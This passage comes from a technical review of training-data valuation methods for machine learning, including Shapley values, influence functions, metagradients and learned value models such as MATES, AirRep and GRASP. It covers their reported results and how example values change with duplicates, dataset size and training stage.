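*Fast-DataShapley* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) amortizes over queries instead of training examples. Its network takes a test image and a label and returns the values of 100 fixed training images for that prediction. It works for new test images, but it can't value a new training image. The payoff v(S) is the probability that a model trained on the subset S assigns to the label.

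This network doesn't need Shapley values to learn from, not even noisy ones. According to a theorem from 1988, if we give each training example a fixed score and predict v(S) by adding up the scores of the examples in S, the Shapley values give the best fit in a weighted least-squares sense, provided the scores must add up to the full gain. The network's outputs φ_i can therefore learn directly from the payoffs, using the loss:

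L = E[(v(S) − v(∅) − Σ_{i∈S} φ_i)²]

The average is over test images, labels and random subsets. A subset's probability is proportional to (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)], which favours very small and very large subsets. After each prediction, the method adds the same amount to every φ_i so that the values sum to the full gain.

We can check this on the earlier case with two examples. Accuracy rose by 20 points with example 1 alone, by 10 with example 2 alone and by 24 with both. Scores of 20 and 10 fit the first two results exactly, but they add up to 30 instead of 24. Subtracting 3 from each gives 17 and 7, which are the Shapley values.

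Finding v(S) still requires training a model on each subset, so Sun, Xiong and colleagues add three shortcuts. The first stops training each model after ten passes. The second groups the training images and treats each group other than the one being valued as a single player. The third treats every group as a single player and splits its value equally among its images. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results. The last column is the test loss after removing the 10% of training images with the highest values, so a higher loss means the removed images mattered more.

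| Method | Computing time | Loss after removing top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Data Shapley | 33,228 s | 1.14 |
| FreeShap (approximates retraining) | 3,173 s | 2.25 |
| Fast-DataShapley | 4,324 s | 4.52 |
| With early stopping | 1,120 s | 2.30 |
| With partial grouping | 396 s | 2.15 |
| With full grouping | 259 s | 6.87 |

Fast-DataShapley was about eight times faster than Data Shapley without shortcuts, and 128 times faster with full grouping. It is unknown how close its outputs are to true Shapley values, because calculating those would take too much compute.

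The removal test also favors the new method. The older methods gave each training image one value for the whole test set, while Fast-DataShapley calculated new values for each test image. The 100 training images came from ten classes of equal size, so removing the top 10% can remove every image in the test image's class. Full grouping treats each class as one player and gives its images equal values, yet it had the highest loss in the table. A method's result therefore seems to depend more on identifying the right class than on ranking the images within it.

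Early stopping is an example of the bias problem. Sun, Xiong and colleagues prove that if early stopping changes every payoff by less than ε, each Shapley value changes by at most 2ε. But the payoffs are probabilities, so the Shapley values of 100 images average at most 0.01. With an ε of 0.01, the bound allows an error of 0.02, twice that maximum average.

### Imitating influence scores

*Neural Networks for Learnable and Scalable Influence Estimation of Instruction Fine-Tuning Data* (Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür, 2025) uses a much smaller network. It predicts how much a text from the training data will help with a text from the target set. An existing embedding model turns each text into 1,024 numbers, which the network takes as input. The network has a single hidden layer of 100 units and 204,900 parameters in total.

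The network learned to imitate the scores of existing selection methods, including LESS and DELIFT, which scores pairs using a language model's predictions. It was trained on 5% of the training examples paired with 5% of the target examples, or 0.25% of all pairs. A version for SelectIT, which scores examples individually, takes one text at a time. Using the network reduced scoring time by 77–99%. This figure excludes the embedding model, which is far larger than the network, on the grounds that many developers already compute embeddings for other purposes.

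Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on data chosen with either the original scores or the imitated ones. For comparison, they calculated each method's scores with DistilGPT2, a small language model. The table shows accuracy on MMLU. Random selection reached 71.9%, and training on all the data reached 81.6%.

| Selection method | Original scores | Imitated scores | Scores from DistilGPT2 |
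|---|---|---|---|
| SelectIT | 73.0% | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| LESS | 76.7% | 76.5% | 74.1% |
| DELIFT (embedding version) | 79.8% | 79.8% | 76.1% |
| DELIFT | 83.1% | 83.6% | 78.5% |

The imitated scores worked as well as the originals for selecting data, even though the network wasn't very good at predicting individual DELIFT scores. Its mean squared error was 0.067, which means a typical error of about 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was about the same for new examples as for those in the training pairs, which Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür take as evidence that the network doesn't need retraining when new data arrive.

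Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür compare the network's error with those of random guessing and of always predicting zero, but both are easy to beat. A better baseline is to always predict the average score. Its error equals the variance of the scores, which would be 0.083 if they were spread evenly from 0 to 1. With four embedding models, the network's error on pairs of new examples was between 0.083 and 0.089, so its predictions may contain little information about individual pairs. Selection could still work because it combines each training example's scores over many target examples, which cancels some of the errors.

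The last column of the table suggests that imitating a large model's scores works better than calculating scores with a much smaller model. But the choice of small model matters. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* found that a stand-in of a different size gave similar attribution scores if it came from the same family of architectures, but not if its architecture was mismatched. *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM FineTuning* proposes a way to overcome the weaknesses of off-the-shelf stand-ins, one of which is that they can't be adjusted to match the target model's influence scores.

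Even a perfect imitation would reproduce the faults of the original scores. If LESS gives higher scores to examples in the same format as the target, a network trained on those scores will learn to do the same.

### Refitting the model during pretraining

A document's value can change as a language model learns, so a network that imitates scores from one checkpoint may go out of date. *MATES* (Yu, Das and Xiong, 2024) deals with this by repeatedly refitting its small model, BERT-base, a text encoder with about 110 million parameters.

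Yu, Das and Xiong train BERT-base to predict, from a single passage, how much training on it would help the current model. To get examples, they copy the current checkpoint, train the copy for one step on one passage, and record how much the loss falls on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test. They do this for a sample of passages, fit BERT-base to the results and use it to score the whole pool. They then sample 20% of the pool for the next 10,000 steps, favoring passages with higher scores, and repeat the process. The first 10,000 steps use random data.

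Rankings changed a lot between checkpoints. A Wikipedia passage about American football ranked second out of 80,000 after 20,000 steps, but 22,998th after 30,000. Late in pretraining, the predictions of refitted models had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with the measured scores on held-out passages. Models fitted only once stayed below 0.5, and selecting data with them led to lower accuracy.

Yu, Das and Xiong pretrained models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens from C4. Selecting data with MATES instead of at random raised average accuracy on nine tests from 44.5% to 45.8% for the smaller model and from 46.4% to 47.5% for the larger one. Each average has a sampling error of roughly half a point, so the gains are probably real, but their size is uncertain.

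In MATES, selection took 11.5% of the total compute for the larger model: 4.1% to measure 160,000 scores, 0.1% to fit BERT-base, and 7.3% to score the pool. Even with selection included, MATES matched the final accuracy of random selection with 43.3% of the compute. The baseline was random text from C4, so the saving could be smaller on data that is already well filtered.

Like DataRater's scores, the measured scores reflect only a short stretch of training, in this case a single step. They also reflect the effect of each passage on its own, which could be different in a normal batch. BERT-base learns both biases no matter how well it fits the scores. Testing it on new passages from the pool doesn't reveal them, because those passages' scores are biased in the same ways.

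### From one example to a pair

MATES also assumes that passages contribute independently. Yu, Peng and colleagues found in *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling* (2025) that choosing passages by their individual scores diverged from choosing them jointly after about a hundred passages, which is fewer than in a typical pretraining batch. Their method, Group-MATES, trains the checkpoint on one passage and then on a second, and trains a small model to predict the combined change in loss.

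The small model gives each passage an individual score u and an embedding. Its prediction for a pair is:

u_1 − α(similarity / β − 1)·u_2

The similarity of the two embeddings ranges from −1 to 1, and α and β are learned numbers that both start at 1. With those starting values, two unrelated passages (similarity 0) are worth u_1 + u_2. Two passages with the same embedding (similarity 1) are worth only u_1, so the second passage adds nothing. At a similarity of −1, the second passage counts twice.

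Most pairs of web documents have little to do with each other, so a random sample of pairs would teach the model little about interactions. After a first round of training, Yu, Peng and colleagues use the model to find passages with especially high or low scores, pair them with the most and least similar passages, and measure the effects of those pairs. The method chooses data one passage at a time, based on each passage's predicted interactions with those already chosen. It works separately within clusters of similar passages, which avoids comparing every pair in the pool.

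They tested Group-MATES on DCLM, a benchmark whose pool has already gone through extensive cleaning, deduplication and filtering. The score combines 22 tasks.

| Selection | 412M model | 1.4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.214 | 0.295 |
| MATES | 0.223 | 0.303 |
| Group-MATES | 0.235 | 0.307 |

The relative gain over random selection was 10% for the smaller model but only 4% for the larger one. The lead over MATES shrank from 5.6% to 1.3%. Models of the same size were trained on the same number of tokens, so the comparison doesn't count the compute used to select data. For the smaller model, that compute would have been enough for about 14% more training on random data.

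The training scores cover only two steps and two passages, and the method extends them to whole datasets by adding up the scores of pairs. It can therefore learn that two passages duplicate each other, but not that three passages are useful only together.

### Learning from the results of retraining

The most direct way to avoid biased scores is to train the small model on the results of retraining. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu et al., 2025) does this with AirRep, a 30-million-parameter encoder that converts each text into an embedding of 384 numbers. AirRep starts as GTE-Small, a text-embedding model, and is trained so that the embeddings of a query and a group of training examples predict how much the group helps with the query.

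To create AirRep's training data, the researchers drew 10,000 random groups of 1,000 examples, fine-tuned a language model with 0.5 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-0.5B) on each group, and recorded its losses on held-out examples. AirRep trains on pairs of these groups, learning to give the higher score to the group that led to a lower loss on a given held-out example. Its training loss is the same kind used for reward models. Training ignores pairs with nearly equal results, because chance could easily have decided which group did better.

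The derivation for squared error doesn't apply exactly to this ranking loss. But if the noise is equally likely to favour either group, the better group still scores higher more often than not, so AirRep can learn the right order. It can't learn the size of the effect on the loss, because the normalized training scores and the ranking loss discard the original scale.

For a query x and a group of examples z_1 to z_n, let s_i be the dot product of the embeddings of x and z_i. The group's score is:

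f(x, S) = Σ_i α_i s_i, where α_i = e^|s_i| / Σ_j e^|s_j|

The weights α_i emphasize the few examples most closely related to the query. They also let AirRep represent overlap between examples. In a group of three examples with dot products of 2, 0 and 0, the score is about 1.57. If we replace one of the last two examples with a copy of the first, the score rises to only 1.87, so the second relevant example adds much less than the first.

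Sun, Liu and colleagues tested AirRep on four collections of instructions and answers, none of which shared examples with its training data. For each collection, they retrained the language model on 100 random subsets and calculated the linear datamodeling score (LDS). LoGra, in the table below, is an influence function that uses shortened gradients and K-FAC.

| Method | Numbers stored per example | FLAN | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF | Average |
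|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirRep | 384 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| LoGra | 18,432 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| LESS | 8,196 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| TracIn | 18,432 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| GTE-Small | 384 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

AirRep's large lead on Alpaca and SafeRLHF is impressive because the encoder hadn't trained on those datasets. On FLAN and Tulu, it was barely ahead of LoGra. Much of AirRep's advantage comes from how it weights examples when combining them. A version that simply averaged the embeddings had a mean LDS of 0.20, close to LoGra's 0.18. Adding the same kind of weighting to LoGra hardly helped.

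The encoder also worked for larger models. Without further training, it predicted the results of fine-tuning Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters about as well as the best gradient methods.

These scores are lower than MAGIC's 0.96, but the tests measure different things. MAGIC predicts what happens when nearly all the data remain. AirRep was trained on groups containing 1% of a pool of 100,000 examples, so it estimates how useful an example is to a model that has seen few others. On the diagonal that connects influence functions with Shapley values, MAGIC works near t = 1 and AirRep near t = 0.01.

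### When the training compute pays off

Once trained, AirRep processes examples about 80 times faster than LoGra and stores 1/48 as many numbers for each. Sun, Liu and colleagues estimate that, including training, AirRep uses less compute than LoGra when there are more than about 475,000 examples to process. At that point, both methods have used 5.6 GPU-hours. With 24 GPU-hours, AirRep could process more than 100 million examples and LoGra about 2 million.

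The break-even point applies to a weaker version of AirRep, trained on about 100,000 examples. Sun, Liu and colleagues chose it to match a smaller version of LoGra whose average LDS was 0.14. The AirRep in the table was trained on 10 million examples, so its break-even point would be much higher for someone training it from scratch. Anyone who can use the existing encoder doesn't need to do that training.

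Reusing the encoder is riskier when the new data contain something its training data lacked. In one test, Sun, Liu and colleagues checked whether the training example with the highest score had the same label as the query. On FLAN's task labels, GTE-Small was 51% accurate and AirRep was 86% accurate. On SafeRLHF, whose labels were "safe" and "unsafe", accuracy fell from 91% with GTE-Small to 87% with AirRep. The researchers suggest it fell because the conversations AirRep had trained on contained nothing harmful.

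AirRep's scores also depend only on the text of the examples and the query, so they are the same for two models fine-tuned on the same data with different seeds, as Shapley values are. The LDS can't reveal this weakness because, as *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* points out, it doesn't measure how well a method explains one specific checkpoint.

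## What happens to a value when the rest of the training set changes?

AirRep gives an example the same embedding whatever else is in the training set. But deleting, adding or replacing other examples can change how much the model needs that example, and therefore its actual value.

Suppose a model earns 1 point for knowing one fact and 0.5 points for knowing another. Example A and its duplicate A′ both teach the first fact, and B teaches the second. The table shows what each example is worth before and after A′ is deleted. The leave-one-out rows give the points the model loses without each example.

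| | A | A′ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, full set | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shapley, full set | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Leave-one-out, after deleting A′ | 1 | – | 0.5 |
| Shapley, after deleting A′ | 1 | – | 0.5 |

A itself has not changed, but its leave-one-out value rises from 0 to 1 and its Shapley value doubles. B keeps its value because it has nothing in common with the other two.

The example also shows when Shapley values fail as a selection rule. In the full set all three values are 0.5, yet A and B together give 1.5 points, while A and A′ give only 1. Picking the examples with the highest values is safe if each example has a fixed score and performance always rises with the sum of those scores. Duplicates break this condition because A and A′ would have the same score, so if that score is positive, adding A′ to A should improve performance, but it has no effect.

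### What sums of scores leave out

The same problem affects metagradients. We can see it by adding the next term to the straight-line approximation of f:

f(w) ≈ f(**1**) + Σ_i g_i(w_i − 1) + ½ Σ_i Σ_j c_ij(w_i − 1)(w_j − 1)

Here g_i is the metagradient of example i. The interaction c_ij is the rate at which g_i changes as the weight of example j changes. Removing a set D of examples then has two effects:

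change in f ≈ −Σ_{i∈D} g_i + ½ Σ_{i∈D} c_ii + Σ_{pairs in D} c_ij

new metagradient of example k ≈ g_k − Σ_{i∈D} c_ik

Adding up individual scores gives only the first term of the first line. The second line shows how the remaining examples' scores go out of date. Interactions cause both problems, so if they are small, the scores add up correctly and stay valid for longer.

For the three examples above, Owen's multilinear extension is x_A + x_A′ − x_A·x_A′ + 0.5x_B, where each x is the probability that the example is present. At the full set, the slopes for A and A′ are both 0, so adding them predicts that deleting both copies would change nothing. Deleting both actually loses 1 point, and the interaction between A and A′, which is −1, accounts for that loss. Because of the same interaction, removing A′ raises the slope for A from 0 to 1.

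Removing m examples leaves out m(m − 1)/2 pairwise interactions, so doubling m roughly quadruples the number left out.

Random deletions can hide this error. Suppose 1,000 training examples teach 100 facts, with ten copies of each, and every leave-one-out effect is zero. If we delete 100 examples at random, the chance of losing all ten copies of a particular fact is less than one in ten billion, so the prediction that nothing will change is almost certain to be right. But if we delete all ten copies of one fact, which make up 1% of the data, the model loses that fact completely, even though the scores again predicted no loss.

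In less extreme datasets, random deletions do remove some related pairs. But when all the subsets are the same size, much of the resulting error is the same for each subset and doesn't affect the LDS.

Deleting the examples with the highest scores for one query is a harder test. These examples tend to push the model in similar directions, so their interactions are more likely to have the same sign and add up. But this test can miss exact duplicates, which may have low scores because each copy makes the others unnecessary. Finding duplicates requires deleting similar examples together, whatever their scores.

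### Removing related groups

In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) ran this kind of test on logistic regression with five datasets, including hospital records, emails and handwritten digits. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups of training examples, ranging in size from 0.25% to 25% of the training set. Some groups were random, and others contained examples with similar features, similar gradients or the same label, or with especially high or low influence on a test example.

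Influence functions ranked the groups well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between predicted and actual effects. They were much worse at predicting the size of the effects, usually underestimating it. The high correlations may partly reflect the hundredfold range in group size, since larger groups tend to have larger effects. Differences in group size don't raise an LDS in this way, because it compares subsets of equal size.

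For groups made up of identical copies, Koh and colleagues derived a simple correction to the predicted effect on a model's output:

actual effect ≈ predicted effect / (1 − m·h)

Here m is the number of copies removed, and h is roughly the share of the loss's curvature that one copy supplies in its own direction. For the earlier model trained on 1, 2, 3 and 10, m = 1 and h = ¼. The influence function predicted a change of −1.5, and dividing that by 0.75 gives the true change of −2.

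The correction also shows how the ranking can fail. If we remove ten copies that each supply 9% of the curvature, the actual effect is ten times the predicted one. If each copy supplies only 1%, the actual effect is 1.1 times the predicted one. Two groups with the same predicted effect could therefore differ ninefold in their actual effect, depending on how much of the curvature the remaining data supplies. Koh and colleagues built artificial datasets in which the rankings were poor for this reason, and others in which some predictions had the wrong sign. They couldn't explain why the predictions were so much better on real datasets.

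A partial remedy is to recalculate the Hessian without the group before making the prediction. The predictions were then accurate on most of the datasets Koh and colleagues checked, but each group requires a new matrix inverse.

They also studied groups that arise naturally, using MultiNLI, a collection of 392,702 sentence pairs labelled by whether the two sentences agree, contradict each other or do neither. Paid workers wrote the second sentence of each pair, so each worker's examples formed a group. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing one worker's examples was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the type of text. Retraining without the 35,000 or so examples from the most prolific worker made the model worse overall. But across all the workers, the number of examples contributed didn't predict influence, so paying per example would have been a poor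 way to reward useful data.

All these models were logistic regressions, and Koh and colleagues left open whether the same patterns hold for neural networks. MAGIC's near-perfect results for random deletions don't show whether they do, for the reasons above.

### What an example is worth in a larger dataset

Developers often add data instead of removing it. Covert, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning*, measured how an example's contribution changes as the dataset around it grows. They trained logistic regressions, small neural networks and support vector machines on random sets of 100 to 1,000 examples, with and without the example in question. The average contribution of example z to a dataset of size k closely followed a power law:

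contribution ≈ a(z) / k^α(z)

This formula explained 93–99% of the variation across examples and dataset sizes, for three datasets and all three types of model. The exponent α was most often between 1 and 1.5. When a dataset grows from 100 to 1,000 examples, the contribution falls to a tenth if α is 1 and to about a thirtieth if α is 1.5.

Because the exponents differ between examples, their ranking by value changes as the dataset grows. Suppose one example contributes 10/k^1.5 and another contributes 0.5/k. At k = 100, the first is worth 0.01 and the second 0.005. They are equal at k = 400, and at k = 1,000 the second is worth about 1.6 times as much. For logistic regression, the examples whose value lasted longest tended to lie close to the boundary between the two classes. Covert and colleagues suggest that almost any example helps the model find the boundary when the dataset is small.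 Once the dataset is large, the boundary may already be accurate, and only examples close to it still help adjust it.

They compared their size-specific scores with distributional Shapley values, which Ghorbani, Kim and Zou introduced in 2020. An ordinary Shapley value depends on the exact list of other examples. The distributional version replaces that list with random draws from a population:

value(z) = (1/m) Σ_{k=0}^{m−1} E[v(S ∪ {z}) − v(S)]

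In this formula, S is a random set of k examples and m is the size of the largest dataset considered. The formula doesn't include any particular neighbour, so deleting one doesn't change the result, but the result does depend on m. Suppose 1% of the population are copies of A. Adding A to a set of k examples earns the point only if the set has no copy yet, which has probability 0.99^k. Averaging over set sizes gives A a value of about 0.63 for m = 100 and 0.10 for m = 1,000. Neither figure shows whether our actual dataset contains a copy.

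In the main test, Covert and colleagues chose 20 examples from a pool of 1,000 and added them to random datasets of two sizes. The table shows the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over 1,000 repetitions. IMDB is a set of film reviews.

| Examples chosen by | CIFAR-10, added to 100 | IMDB, added to 100 | CIFAR-10, added to 1,000 | IMDB, added to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted value at size 100 | 3.28 | 2.22 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
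| Predicted value at size 1,000 | 1.99 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Distributional Shapley value | 2.06 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Random choice | 2.01 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The best choices for a small dataset were hardly better than random ones for a larger dataset, and vice versa. Shapley values worked well only at the larger size. This is a little surprising, because contributions are largest in small datasets, so we might expect these contributions to dominate the average. On the third dataset, from particle physics, the intended size made little difference.

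These scores account for the size of the existing dataset but not its contents. Covert and colleagues say that a better selection method would need to account for both, since choosing many high-ranked examples can select examples that overlap. Their largest training sets were also tiny compared with those used for language models.

### When more people contribute data

Adding contributors also reduces the value of each one's data. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, worked out how fast this happens when the players are data owners instead of single examples. They keep one owner's dataset fixed and add more and more owners from the same population. They assume that performance depends smoothly on the mix of data in the combined dataset.

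Let n_i be the number of examples that owner i has, and n̄ the average number per owner. When owner i joins k others, the mix of the combined dataset shifts towards that owner's data by a fraction of about n_i/(k·n̄). Let d_i be the rate at which performance changes as the overall mix shifts in that direction. The gain is then about d_i·n_i/(k·n̄). The Shapley value averages over all coalition sizes, so for I owners:

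value of owner i ≈ (n_i / n̄) · d_i · (1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/(I − 1)) / I

The last factor is about 0.28 for 10 owners, 0.052 for 100 and 0.0075 for 1,000, so each owner's value falls slightly more slowly than 1/I. The factor is the same for everyone, so as the population grows, the ranking should settle into the order of n_i·d_i. The crossings that Covert and colleagues found may be compatible with this, because the formula describes a limit that datasets may approach slowly. Tamine and colleagues prove that the part the formula omits shrinks like 1/I, while the main term shrinks like (log I)/I, which is only about 7 times as large as 1/I for 1,000 owners.

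The formula isn't suitable for setting payments. The average of d_i over the population, weighted by dataset size, is zero because the owners' differences from the average mix cancel out. The total gain to be shared among the owners must therefore come from the part that the formula omits. Influence scores also average to zero at the minimum of a convex loss. Tamine and colleagues propose using the main term as a reference for checking Shapley estimates when there are too many owners to calculate exact values.

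The formula also assumes that new owners resemble the existing population. If a thousand owners join with data just like owner i's, the average mix moves towards owner i's data, and d_i shrinks towards zero.

### Predicting a particular change to a pretraining set

A developer deciding between several ways to cut a training set needs predictions about those specific sets. Min, Chen and Li (2026), in *GRASP*, estimate the value of a whole set of documents, including a penalty for overlap. Suppose training on a set T moves the model's parameters by −η Σu_i, where u_i is the direction associated with document i and η is the step size. Let g be the gradient of the target loss, and let β be a limit on how sharply that loss curves. The improvement in the target loss is then at least:

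η Σ_{i∈T} g·u_i − (βη²/2) ‖Σ_{i∈T} u_i‖²

The first part adds up the documents' individual scores. The second contains the interactions, because expanding the square gives a term 2u_i·u_j for every pair. If all the directions have length 1, the squared length of the sum is 4 for two identical documents, 2 for two unrelated ones and 0 for two with opposite directions. The formula therefore penalizes duplicates most. To account for all the pairs at once, we only have to add up the directions and measure the length of the result.

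GRASP uses a modified version of this bound. It replaces each direction with short lists of numbers calculated from the model's last layer, splits the penalty into several parts, and tunes their weights on development tasks. Preparation took 0.27 days, compared with 2.2 days for TracIn or TRAK. Scoring 100,000 candidate subsets then took about five seconds.

To test the predictions, Min and colleagues retrained a 50-million-parameter language model on different subsets of a 10-billion-token pool of web text. They compared predicted and actual performance on five question-answering tests. The average rank correlation for whole-test performance was 0.361 for GRASP, 0.174 for TracIn, 0.118 for TRAK and 0.051 for keyword search. On SciQ, a science test, GRASP's correlation was 0.42 for the whole test but averaged 0.22 for individual test items.

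On the same test, Min and colleagues varied how much of the data each subset contained. The table compares GRASP with a version that only adds up document scores.

| Share of data kept | Sum of scores | GRASP |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.29 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 95% | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| 99% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The interaction terms helped most with large deletions and made no difference when 99% of the data remained, as we would expect if the importance of pairs grows with the square of the amount removed. The individual rows may be unreliable, though, because the correlation for keyword search fell from 0.19 to −0.69 between the 90% and 95% rows.

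It's also unclear whether GRASP works by recognizing overlap. Averaged over the five tests, the sum of document scores had a correlation of 0.086, and the pair terms alone had a correlation of 0.246. When Min and colleagues shuffled the similarities as a control, so that each belonged to the wrong pair of documents, the correlation only fell to 0.237. This small drop from the pair terms alone suggests that knowing which documents resemble each other added very little. They point out that the full method did much better than the shuffled version, at 0.360, but the pair terms alone are the closer comparison.

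Min and colleagues also used GRASP to choose data for a 1-billion-parameter model. The model's loss on held-out web text was 2.942, compared with 2.964 for random selection, and its accuracy on SciQ was 34.0%, compared with 32.0%. The published percentages all match whole numbers of correct answers out of 256. If the test used 256 questions, the gain on SciQ is only five questions.

### Choosing what data to collect next

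Dass, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *GUILD*, use metagradients to decide what data to collect, and recalculate them after every round. Their robots learn by imitating demonstrations. The goal is to do well at a task in a place where collecting data is difficult, such as a customer's kitchen, using demonstrations from other places. They also have a few demonstrations of the target task, between 3 and 5 in simulation and between 15 and 50 in the real world. GUILD works as follows:

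1. A vision-language model, which can read images as well as text, proposes practice tasks that resemble the target task.
2. People or scripted controllers record a few demonstrations of each.
3. MAGIC calculates how extra weight on each demonstration would affect the loss on the target demonstrations.
4. GUILD averages these scores for each practice task and collects another batch of demonstrations for the best one.
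5. It retrains the model on the larger dataset, recalculates all the scores and chooses again.

From time to time, the vision-language model receives the current ranking and proposes new practice tasks. Dass and colleagues recalculate the scores because a metagradient applies only to the current dataset, and practising the same task repeatedly is likely to make further demonstrations of it less useful. The method also assumes that adding a new demonstration will have about the same effect as giving more weight to existing ones.

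The metagradients usually cover only the last 50 to 100 training steps, after a warm-up. That is within the range where Lee and colleagues obtained accurate predictions for language models, although nobody has run the same retraining test on these robot models. Each calculation takes 10–15 minutes on four graphics processors. A simulated run of 30 rounds takes 7–8 hours.

On three simulated tasks, robots trained on GUILD's data succeeded 68%, 70% and 57% of the time. On each task, GUILD matched or beat every automated alternative, including one that collected equal amounts of data for every practice task the vision-language model proposed. It also beat the average of eight roboticists who planned their own data collection, though some of them beat it on particular tasks. With real robots, it performed about 25% better on average than equal collection. In one real-world comparison, it beat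 training on all the available data, which included demonstrations from the target location.

These results show that the whole system works, but not how much recalculating the scores contributes, because none of the comparisons uses a version that scores the practice tasks once and keeps those scores. The proposals also matter a lot. When the vision-language model wasn't given the rankings, average success in simulation fell from 65% to 59%. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered success by 17 points on one task and raised it by 7 on another.

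Dass and colleagues also checked whether datasets with higher average scores produced robots that succeeded more often. The rank correlation was 0.75 and 0.78 for two of the simulated tasks but −0.23 for the third. On the third task, the datasets led to fairly similar success rates, which makes ranking them harder. Each correlation was also calculated from a small number of datasets.

### Larger models and later stages of training

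An example's value can change with the model or the length of training, even if the training set stays the same. For whole datasets, using a larger model seems to change the value only modestly. *Small-to-Large Generalization* trained language models with 57 million and 760 million parameters on the same range of data mixtures. The small models used 175 times less compute, but their losses correlated highly with those of the large ones. The strength of the correlation depended on the test data and the size of the small model.

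A high correlation between small and large models is easier to achieve across mixtures than across individual documents, because some mixtures suit a particular test much better than others regardless of model size. Even when the correlation is high, the best mixture for a small model may not be the best for a large one.

The evidence for individual examples is weaker. Covert and colleagues compared the exponents they had measured for different types of model and found correlations from 0.26 to 0.50 on CIFAR-10 and the film reviews, and from −0.04 to 0.18 on the particle physics data. An example that keeps its value in one type of model may therefore not keep it in another.

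Values can also change sign during training. Hoogland (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, argues that this is normal for neural networks because they learn in distinct stages. The argument is based on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of models in which many parameter settings fit the data equally well. According to this theory, such models go through abrupt transitions rather than steadily approaching a single solution. Hoogland predicts that the influence of one example on another can peak sharply or change sign at these transitions. Experiments with a toy model that gradually learned a hierarchy of categories supported the prediction. In language models, changes in the influence between tokens also coincided with known stages of learning.

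Suppose a model is learning to tell animals from plants. An example about salmon helps it answer questions about canaries, because both are animals. Later, when the model is learning to tell fish from birds, the same example may push its answers about canaries in the wrong direction. A score averaged over the whole run could be close to zero even though the example affected those answers at both stages.

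The sign can change without a new stage of learning. In the two-step training run described earlier, the metagradient of x = 1 was positive, but one more step would have made it negative because the parameter had moved past 1.

If training continues for long enough, the values should mostly stop changing. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that for plain gradient descent with a suitably shrinking learning rate, the derivative taken through the run approaches the influence function, provided training settles at a local minimum and some further conditions hold. The derivative also keeps a component in the directions where the loss is flat, which depends on the history of the run and may never settle. Developers usually stop training large language models long before they reach a minimum, so they can't use the theorem to decide when it is safe to stop recalculating values.

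### Recalculating scores or reusing a value model

Metagradients, influence functions and ordinary Shapley values score each example relative to a particular dataset. A new example has no score until someone calculates one, and adding it can make the existing scores wrong. GUILD deals with this by recalculating all the scores after each batch, which is practical for a small robot model that trains for a few hundred steps. For a large language model, each recalculation would take several times as much compute as the training run.

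Value models avoid this work. DataRater can score documents written after it was trained, and the weighting rule that Driss and colleagues learned from 45,000 pairs also improved training on the full set of 155,000. But these models score each example from that example alone, so they would give A the same score whether or not A′ was in the dataset.

A value model's scores can depend on how common a text was in the model's original training data, as well as on the text itself. If that data contains many copies of a text, the metagradient of each copy will be small, and the model will learn to give such text a low score. It will then give a low score even to the only copy in another dataset. If the text was rare in the original data, the model may score the thousandth copy in another dataset as highly as the first.

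Refitting the value model, as MATES does during pretraining, corrects for what the language model has already learned, but the next selection can still include two copies of the same passage. To prevent this, a method has to compare each candidate with the data already chosen. Group-MATES and GRASP account for this overlap, but DataRater and the rule from Driss and colleagues don't, so anyone using those two needs to remove duplicates separately. Ordinary deduplication finds copies and near-copies but misses documents that state the same fact in different words.
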